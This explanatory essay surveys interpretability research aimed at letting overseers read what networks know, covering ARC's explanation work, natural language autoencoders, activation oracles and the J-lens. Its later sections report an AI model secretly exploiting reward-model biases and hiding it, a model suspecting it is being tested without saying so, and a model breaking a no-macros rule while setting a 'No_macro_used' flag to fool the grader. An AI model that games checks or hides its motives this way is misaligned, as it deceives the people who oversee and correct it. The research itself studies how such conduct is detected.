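The conjecture also allows for behaviour that has no explanation. ARC imagines a circuit that uses only the first 10 bits of its input and happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible combinations. The explanation should include the fact that only those 10 bits matter, but not a reason for the 49 per cent, because there is none. The estimating procedure can check the combinations itself.

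ARC expects an explanation to be in a formal language and used by an algorithm, so people would not need to be able to read it. It might be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, suggests that the principle might serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. On that definition, a network could be fully interpreted without any person understanding it. An overseer might learn from such an explanation how often a model would do something catastrophic, provided that someone could define "catastrophic" precisely, but would not learn what the model knows about proteins.

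### Weights with no structure at all

In 2025 ARC found procedures that compete with sampling on several problems involving random objects, such as how often a random logical formula is true. The Alignment Research Center has since developed these into more general methods. Its main result so far concerns networks that have not been trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Given the weights of a particular random network, they estimate its average output without running it on a single input:

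1. They start with inputs that follow a bell curve, whose statistics they know exactly.
2. For each layer, they calculate the average of each activation, how activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. These statistics are the cumulants of the distribution.
3. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in a known way. For the non-linear step that follows, they use a series approximation and cut it off at a chosen order, K.
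4. At the last layer, the calculated average is the estimate.

For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. To reach a small enough error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so its advantage grows with width. The proof covers networks with polynomial non-linear steps. In experiments with a more common type of network, 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

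The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no examples of such an event.

These random networks are easy to estimate because they lack structure, which is also what rules out a short proof. Once someone knows that the weights were drawn at random from a certain distribution, the errors cancel as expected and there is little else to explain. Training changes this because gradient descent may make a particular high-order statistic important, and the method would drop that statistic with the rest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random network to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update an explanation after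 each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder than the base case. One idea is for the explanation to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random.

In 2026 ARC also ran a contest with the company AIcrowd to find better methods for random networks. AIcrowd's announcement, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, set 17 October as the closing date for work on networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. It describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

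### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

*AlgZoo* (January 2026), the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, gives an idea of how hard it is to find a short and accurate explanation. The networks ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

ARC tests whether it fully understands a network by counting bits of surprise. An explanation usually requires looking up some facts about the weights that could easily have been different, and each of these adds to the total. Anything about the network's accuracy that the explanation doesn't account for also adds to the total. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights.

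The smallest example that ARC works through has 10 weights, reads two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions and shows what the network does in each:

- 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the rough sizes of some of them
- 4 bits for which of two quantities is larger, in four of the regions
- 22 bits for two near-equalities, in the other two regions, each accurate to about one part in 2,000

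The total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks could well match the amount of selection in training. The explanation also predicts the error rate closely. But the method amounts to checking every region. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

Checking every region of a network with 32 weights did not count as an explanation, because the network was already too deep. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and believes it more or less understands this network. It then put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, but did not succeed. That network is right 95.3 per cent of the time on lists of ten numbers.

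ARC did understand part of the network. One neuron keeps roughly the largest number seen so far, leaving out the latest one, and others do the same but leave out a different recent number. This helps because when the number left out is the largest of all, the neuron holds the second largest. This explains five neurons. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to anything simple. Each description is also only approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore could not turn what it understood into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and says that even matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

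This suggests that explanations can be hard to find even when a network is small and people know exactly what task it performs. It doesn't prove that the network has no short explanation, since a better method might find one. A language model with billions of weights is millions of times larger than this one.

### Existing and being findable

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists mostly assume this, and in essentially every case they have eventually explained the surprising results of well-defined experiments. Christiano thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can find a network's abilities, a similar search can find the reasons for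 them. He gives this bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks because people noticed most of the phenomena they later explained, and those phenomena may have been unusually simple. The things gradient descent finds need not be ones that people would notice. Christiano accepts that networks are far more complex than anything mathematicians have explained, but thinks the difference is one of quantity rather than kind.

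Cryptography suggests that a network could have a short explanation that is impractical to find. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble programs so that, given two equally long programs with the same behaviour, no efficient method could tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If someone scrambled a network in this way, the original program might still be a short explanation of it, but there might be no practical way to recover that program from the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives this as a reason to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

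ARC hopes that building the explanation during training would take about as much computation as the training itself. It considers doubling the total computation a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe, but a competitive version of imitative generalisation would have to use less than that.

### The assumption that people can understand

Even if ARC's conjectures are true, they are not enough for imitative generalisation, because people also have to be able to follow z. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability as a whole depends on a similar assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations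 and aids such as external memory. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the class of systems or argue that either form is true. They claim that researchers cannot succeed in explaining networks to people unless at least the weak form holds.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's wider account of networks provides part of the case that every network has a short and accurate explanation. The world has regularities, so data from the world have them too, and a network can do well on new examples only if it has learned some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility. For instance, a single equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. On this view, a network that generalises must contain something more compact than a list of its training examples, and an explanation can describe that.

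But some of what a network learns may not compress into a short explanation. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, networks can memorise answers, even to random data, and can rely on collections of faulty heuristics. Heuristics are a bigger problem for z than memorised facts, because they act together, while people can read each fact separately. A network might identify huskies by adding up thousands of weak clues, such as eye colour, the angle of the light and the presence of a harness. That description is short and true, but it doesn't help anyone label a photograph, and the full list of clues and weightings is too long to use. Such a network could still do well on new photographs from the same pool, so its success there doesn't show that it contains a simple rule.

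Even a very short explanation may be useless to a reader. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a network that learnt board games without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training would fit in a short program, and running it would reproduce every weight. This program describes the network accurately and is far shorter than it. But using the program means repeating the training, and a reader would learn nothing from it about good play. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which hold the same data in less space without making it easier to understand. A network might also use concepts that no explanation could translate into human terms. If these were few and unimportant, the weak principle could still hold, but z would omit whatever depended on them.

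On the other hand, z only has to let people predict as well as the network does. It does not have to describe the network, and a different method might be easier to read. ARC's 432-weight network was trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers, and ARC also built a network by hand for the same task. The hand-built version works out the largest number with each of the ten left out in turn, and it is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. Its method fits in a sentence, while most of the trained network remains unexplained. But ARC could design it only because people already understand the task. For protein folding, nobody knows whether a readable method exists.

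## Can a model be trained to put its activations into words?

A language model already turns its activations into words, but normally it does this to produce the next word of an answer, not to describe what the activations represent. Since 2024 several groups have tried to train models to write such descriptions. If that worked, people could read what a network represents without first finding and labelling its features, and the descriptions could be used to construct z.

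### Readers that learn from known answers

The simplest approach, which needs no training, is to put an activation into a model's input in place of a word and prompt the model to describe it. The descriptions are often wrong, because the model was never trained on inputs that contain activations from its own middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes training a model for the task as a remedy for this mismatch, and *LatentQA* was an early attempt to do so.

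In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave a target model ordinary requests, each preceded by an instruction such as "talk like a pirate", and recorded its activations. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about each instruction. The researchers then trained a copy of the target model, the decoder, to answer the questions from the activations alone. They could check the decoder's answers because they knew the instructions.

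Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracle on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before or after the activations, a task for which any text can supply examples. Training used about a million examples and took ten GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

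The oracles could sometimes read information that was not in the input. In one test, the target models had learnt to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle that had not been trained on activations from such models named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target models had learnt facts about 100 invented people. The oracles were given activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name, then asked open-ended questions about that person. They answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time for three open models and 35 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess without any sign of doubt.

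The need for known answers is a more serious problem for z, because nobody can write an answer key for what a network has discovered about protein folding. An oracle would have to learn from questions about pirates and film reviews and then answer honestly about proteins, which is the strategy imitative generalisation was meant to avoid.

The question can also hint at the answer. If someone asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction.

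### How a natural language autoencoder works

The main method in that paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs neither questions nor answers. An NLA consists of two language models, both built from copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

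1. The target model processes some ordinary text. A program records its activation, h, at one layer and one token, and scales it to length 1. The layer is usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one of the words. It writes a text, t, of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the target model's layers up to the one under study, reads t and produces its own version of the activation, AR(t).
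4. The program measures the squared distance between the two and adjusts both models to reduce it.

Training therefore minimises the average of ‖h − AR(t)‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(t)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, while the reconstructor's is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

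The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with t as the input and h as the correct output. The verbaliser needs a different method because its output is words, and gradients cannot pass back through them. The same obstacle makes a guidebook hard to optimise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. This is a search over texts, but its results are stored in the verbaliser's weights, so the verbaliser can describe a new activation without a new search.

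When both models started as copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 short pieces of text and asked it which four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were informed guesses about what the activations contained.

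This start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took several times as many steps as the one before. A penalty for moving away from the verbaliser's initial behaviour helped keep the text readable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers also use FVE to validate the NLAs they release. A high score shows that training achieved its objective, but is not independent evidence that the descriptions are true.

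### Comparison with imitative generalisation

Imitative generalisation and NLAs both search for text that carries information, and both score the text by what a reader can recover from it.

| | Imitative generalisation | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the text has to account for | The known answers in D | One activation, h |
| Measure of fit | Σ log P(y \| x, z), judged by people | −‖h − AR(t)‖² |
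| Constraint on the text itself | The human prior | A penalty for departing from the starting verbaliser |
| Reader | A person, or a model that imitates one | A model that trains alongside the writer |
| Result | One z for all the data | A separate text for each activation |

The mathematics is closer than the table suggests. Suppose the reader's prediction of h is a bell curve centred on AR(t), with a fixed width. The log probability of the true activation is then a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so a smaller error means a higher likelihood. Let AV₀ be the starting verbaliser and β the weight of the penalty. If the reconstructor stays fixed, the best possible verbaliser writes each text t with a probability proportional to

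AV₀(t | h) × exp(−‖h − AR(t)‖² / β).

This has the form of Bayes's rule, with a prior multiplied by a likelihood. (Anthropic's version rewards the verbaliser for reducing the logarithm of the error, which changes the second factor but not the overall form.)

However, both factors work differently than in imitative generalisation. The human prior would penalise a claim that people found implausible, but AV₀ mainly favours texts that resemble Claude's summaries, so it may not penalise an absurd claim written in the right style. AV₀ also depends on the activation, whereas people are supposed to judge z before they see how well it fits. As for the likelihood, people who read a guidebook already know what its words mean, but the reconstructor learns during training how to interpret the verbaliser's texts, so in principle the two models could develop a code that people would misread.

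An informal test suggests that the reconstructor may not work well on descriptions from other sources. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave it labels that another language model had written for the features of a sparse autoencoder, and compared its output with the features' directions. The match was almost always very bad, although they suspect a flaw in their approach. The verbaliser did better at the reverse task and wrote passable labels for some features, but they don't know why this worked.

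A person could not replace the reconstructor, because nobody can read a paragraph and write down thousands of numbers. People could instead use the description to predict what the model will do next. That would bring the method closer to imitative generalisation, but it would remove the detailed comparison that makes training possible.

Another difference is that an NLA describes what a network represents at one point in one text, while z has to contain what the network has learnt from all its data. Writing a 500-token description for every token in a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would produce 500 billion tokens, and somebody would still have to find the general lessons in them.

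### What the descriptions revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the method on a rhyme. Earlier research had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with that word. Fraser-Taliente's team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

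To test whether the description meant anything, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in it. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. Still, the description was connected to something the model used to choose its rhyme.

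The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that it might represent the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain answers, rather than a belief, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

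The most useful result for an overseer started with an unexplained fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. These references appeared even before the user's mention of vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. References to foreign languages other than that of the reply stayed near zero.

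The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's real language was not English, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. It is hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led them to these examples, since nobody yet knew that what the model believed about the user mattered.

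Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 per cent of cases in one test of destructive behaviour while coding, where Claude never voiced the suspicion, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and strengthened or weakened the model's representation of being tested. The NLA's measurements generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the measurements would have moved the same way if the activation recorded only how artificial a prompt looked.

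### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The researchers also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden motive was already known. Its makers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI investigator had to find the motive behind these habits, a problem similar to one on which introspection adapters had failed.

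The NLA was trained on generic text that did not include the invented documents. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to show one of its habits, applied the NLA to the response and found descriptions that linked the habit to known biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that investigators without access to the model's training data found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

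NLAs also helped when investigators could search all the training data. They did not help when investigators could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because investigators found the invented study almost at once by searching for "reward model". NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of habits investigators found.

These results show that a description can contain knowledge that is missing from the text used to train the NLA. The NLA itself already contained that knowledge, since both of its parts started as copies of the misaligned model. An auditor would also start from a copy in practice, so the test is fair. But the success rate was low and depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a later layer named some of the biases but not the concept of a biased reward model.

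### The cost of reading

Reinforcement learning raised the FVE of an NLA on Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, from 0.38 to 0.71. This took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle on a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours on a newer type of GPU. Since 576 GPU-hours is a tiny part of what it takes to train a large language model, training an NLA may well be competitive.

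An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything much longer, and they also rule out applying NLAs to every token while a model is in training. People therefore have to choose which parts of a long record to read, and they may not know where the important part is.

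In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce this burden by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well for detecting whether a model had invented a fact, because the signs were present throughout the invented passage. It was poor at detecting secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply and faded as more activations were averaged. So an overseer who doesn't know what to look for can't know how much text to average over.

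### What the descriptions leave out

An NLA describes what an activation contains but not how the network produced it or how later layers use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum to do with a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions of activations at different points suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that answer. To check whether the earlier answer had led to the reported one, the researchers used an attribution graph, which showed that the model's attention favoured the earlier answer over the tool's result.

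A z made of descriptions would have the same gap. One description might mention Texas and a later one Austin, but neither would give the rule that takes the network from a state to its capital. People can fill in that rule themselves, but with proteins the missing rule may be what they wanted to learn. NLAs also don't describe the geometry of a network's representations, or how representations from different layers combine. The verbaliser is a large network that nobody can read, so people can't tell which part of an activation led to which sentence, or whether the verbaliser inferred something that wasn't in the activation.

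The method also requires a target model that can already read and write English, because both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target. A network that only predicts protein shapes can't do this, so researchers would have to connect it to a separate language model and find starting descriptions for its activations. Claude could not produce these descriptions by reading a text that people also understand. Even a language model may be unable to verbalise some of what it knows, such as the triggers of certain backdoors.

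### Fine-tuned models and the differences between them

Developers change their models often, so an NLA is much more useful if it still works after a change. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's public NLAs on 20 versions of each of four open models, all trained to hide a secret word. The table shows how far this extra training moved the activations on prompts about the secret, where 1 is the typical spread between unrelated prompts, and how much the FVE changed.

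| Model | Shift in activations | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

For three of the four models, the old NLA worked about as well as before or better. Llama's NLA got much worse on the prompts where the model's new behaviour mattered, though its score had started higher and remained comparable to the original Qwen model's. The old NLA did not work at all on a version of Qwen that had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, most of them code. An overseer could therefore reuse an NLA after light changes but would need a new one after heavy training, which is when a network is likely to have learnt most.

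One can also describe how a model has changed by subtracting the original model's activations from the changed model's and putting the difference into words. This makes sense only if adding or subtracting activations adds or subtracts the corresponding meaning in the descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with analogies, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected word (here, "queen") 80 to 87 per cent of the time and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word.

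The same subtraction between models revealed the secret word for most of the altered versions. It often worked at tokens before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need to guess which question to ask. But the NLA mentioned "book" and "song" for nearly every model, including those with other secrets. Only a comparison across models showed that these words were little evidence of a model's secret.

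Models that had learnt to give bad advice were harder. An AI investigator received a grade out of 5 for working out what each model had learnt, and the averages for three such models were:

- 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several older ways of reading differences and needs no training
- 3.18 with an activation oracle
- 2.67 with an NLA
- 1.80 when it could only question the models

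The NLA's descriptions tended to begin with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the bad advice only in passing. The investigator took the repeated remarks about format as the main finding. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute the descriptions' emphasis on genre and format to the NLA's training.

They then gave two of the NLAs more reinforcement learning, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On models that were not part of this training, the share of descriptions mentioning the word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen's NLA and from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma's. But the bonus brings back the limitation of LatentQA, because somebody must already know the secret to award the bonus.

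### When better reconstruction stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but cannot easily state. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is the kind of knowledge that z needs to capture. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate from the text alone, but there may be no more capable model to use when the aim is to learn what the most capable networks know.

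They also had the verbaliser read 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier activations, and briefly trained it at the end to make fewer false claims about the text. These changes improved most of their results, but did not make the NLA better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

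Every score rose in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbaliser replaced information that mattered to auditors with information that did more to reduce the reconstruction error.

A problem with using reconstruction to find z is that squared error gives the most weight to whatever changes the numbers in an activation most, which may not be what matters most to people. In the diamond vault example, the fact about transistors might make only a small difference to the activations. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 could leave that fact in the 30 per cent of the variance it doesn't explain, with almost no effect on its score.

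### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Gurnee and colleagues that Anthropic released in July 2026, presents a different approach, which reads activations without training a model to describe them. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Forum posts often call it "J-space", but Gurnee and colleagues use that name for what they claim to have found with the method.

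The J-lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Each layer has its own table of numbers, J, which describes how a small change in an activation there would affect the final layer at the same token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by its layer's J, then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Averaging removes effects specific to one context, so the list reflects what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

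Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations. The J-space consists of the activations made by adding a few of these directions together. When the researchers suppressed this part of the activations, the model still spoke fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In their account, the J-space holds the concepts that a model can both report and reason with.

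A ranked list is less expressive than a paragraph but leaves less room for invention, because a fixed calculation produces it. Its main weakness is that each entry is a single token. If an activation represents a black hole, the list may contain only "black". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses such fragments to propose whole phrases, then compares each phrase's effect with the original activation. Across five models, the method put the right phrase in its top ten for 36.6 per cent of 2,400 prompts. Replacing the J-lens with a different lens raised this to 54.5 per cent.

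What lies outside the J-space may matter more for z. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space contains only a small part of what a model represents, and that much automatic processing happens without it. If they are right, a perfect reader of the J-space would give people the concepts that a model can already put into words. The skills the model uses to recognise a face or the function of a protein would mostly remain in the part it cannot report, and people would see only their results.

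## How can an overseer tell a true description from one that merely works?

If z is a labelled network, one of its parts might detect snow. Barnes points out in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* that labelling this part "husky detector" would fit the training data perfectly. In D′ the part would miss the huskies on grass, so the label works on D but is not faithful (true of what the network represents or computes).

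Barnes hopes that the human prior would catch such a label because it clashes with the network's structure. But this check relies on other labels, which may also be wrong. Suppose the snow detector takes input from one part that responds to large pale areas and another that responds to soft, even textures. If z labels these "pale coat" and "thick fur", people would find z plausible, since an animal with a pale coat and thick fur could well be a husky. This z would also fit D perfectly, although all three labels are false.

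Following earlier work on explanations, Šekrst and Geld distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness. An explanation can have either one without the other. If a network had discovered something new about proteins, a true description of what it knew might seem bizarre to biologists, and the human prior would then count against it.

### Good labels for networks that have learnt nothing

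Labels can pass the usual tests even when the network has no knowledge to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same typical size. As a control, they gave a trained model new random numbers in place of a word each time it appeared.

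For each autoencoder, a language model read text that activated each of 100 entries and wrote a label for each entry. It then used each label to judge whether the words highlighted in other text activated the entry. For the largest model, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Labels for random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably worse.

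The labels for a random network can be true. Such a network still responds to the word "dog" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find an entry for "dog" and a language model can label it correctly, even though the network has learnt nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores don't show. In the later layers of trained networks, entries responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while entries in random networks mostly still responded to only one word or a few. The researchers recommend running every such test on a randomised network as well.

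Imitative generalisation has some protection against this, because a z built from a random network would score badly on D. People would learn little from its labels beyond which words were in the input. However, the scoring rule does not protect against the mislabelled snow detector.

### How often the descriptions are false

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce many confabulations, or specific claims that are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model pick out the claims that Claude Opus 4.6's NLA made about the input text and check them against it. About 64 per cent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about details, such as supposed quotations. If errors in the details were independent, a description with three details would get all three right about once in 70 times.

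Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes. They also put more trust in claims that recurred at several tokens, because those were more often true. This approach is reasonable for an auditor who wants a lead. It helps less with z, where the details may be the knowledge that people need. For example, biologists already know that proteins fold, but they want to know why a particular protein folds as it does.

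Those error rates cover only claims that someone can check against the input, not the most interesting ones, which are about what a model was thinking. In one case, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. In the NLA's descriptions, this was a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, but that motive appears nowhere else. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims about motives, though nobody knows how the two rates compare.

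More training doesn't make the descriptions more truthful. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while Anthropic trained its NLAs. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and in each, more than three-quarters of the claims were unsupported by the input. The descriptions were still very informative, because a language model that saw only a description could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

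### Training on false summaries

In 2026 researchers tested how much it matters whether the Claude-written summaries used at the start of an NLA's training are true. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's code and a fifth of its documents, and changed only the summaries.

Reinforcement learning soon removed irrelevant additions from the summaries. When every summary ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 of the 780 rounds, probably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. Expressions of love for Carthage throughout the summaries had almost vanished after 200 rounds.

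False content lasted much longer. The researchers told Claude to work out what mattered for predicting the next words, and then write related nonsense instead. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. After training an NLA on such summaries, they had a stronger version of Claude judge the NLA's claims about 1,000 new texts. In the table, a claim counts as plausible if it is true of the text.

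| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap in reconstruction, but the descriptions that started from false summaries remained almost entirely false. The ordinary NLA also became much less truthful as it got better at reconstruction.

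The researchers offer two hypotheses. The first is that a few true words are enough for good reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, matters far more for reconstruction than the rest. In a side experiment, an NLA that started from only these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The second hypothesis is that the falsehoods themselves carry information. If Claude tends to write about Portuguese fishing villages when a text is about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the crafts from the villages.

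Both could be true. If a few true words make each description useful, most of the description is filler. But if the falsehoods carry information, the description contains real knowledge in a form that would mislead an overseer who read it literally.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and few documents. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, so the percentages may not apply to large models. But that NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor measure of how truthful an NLA is.

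### Identifying an activation without describing it

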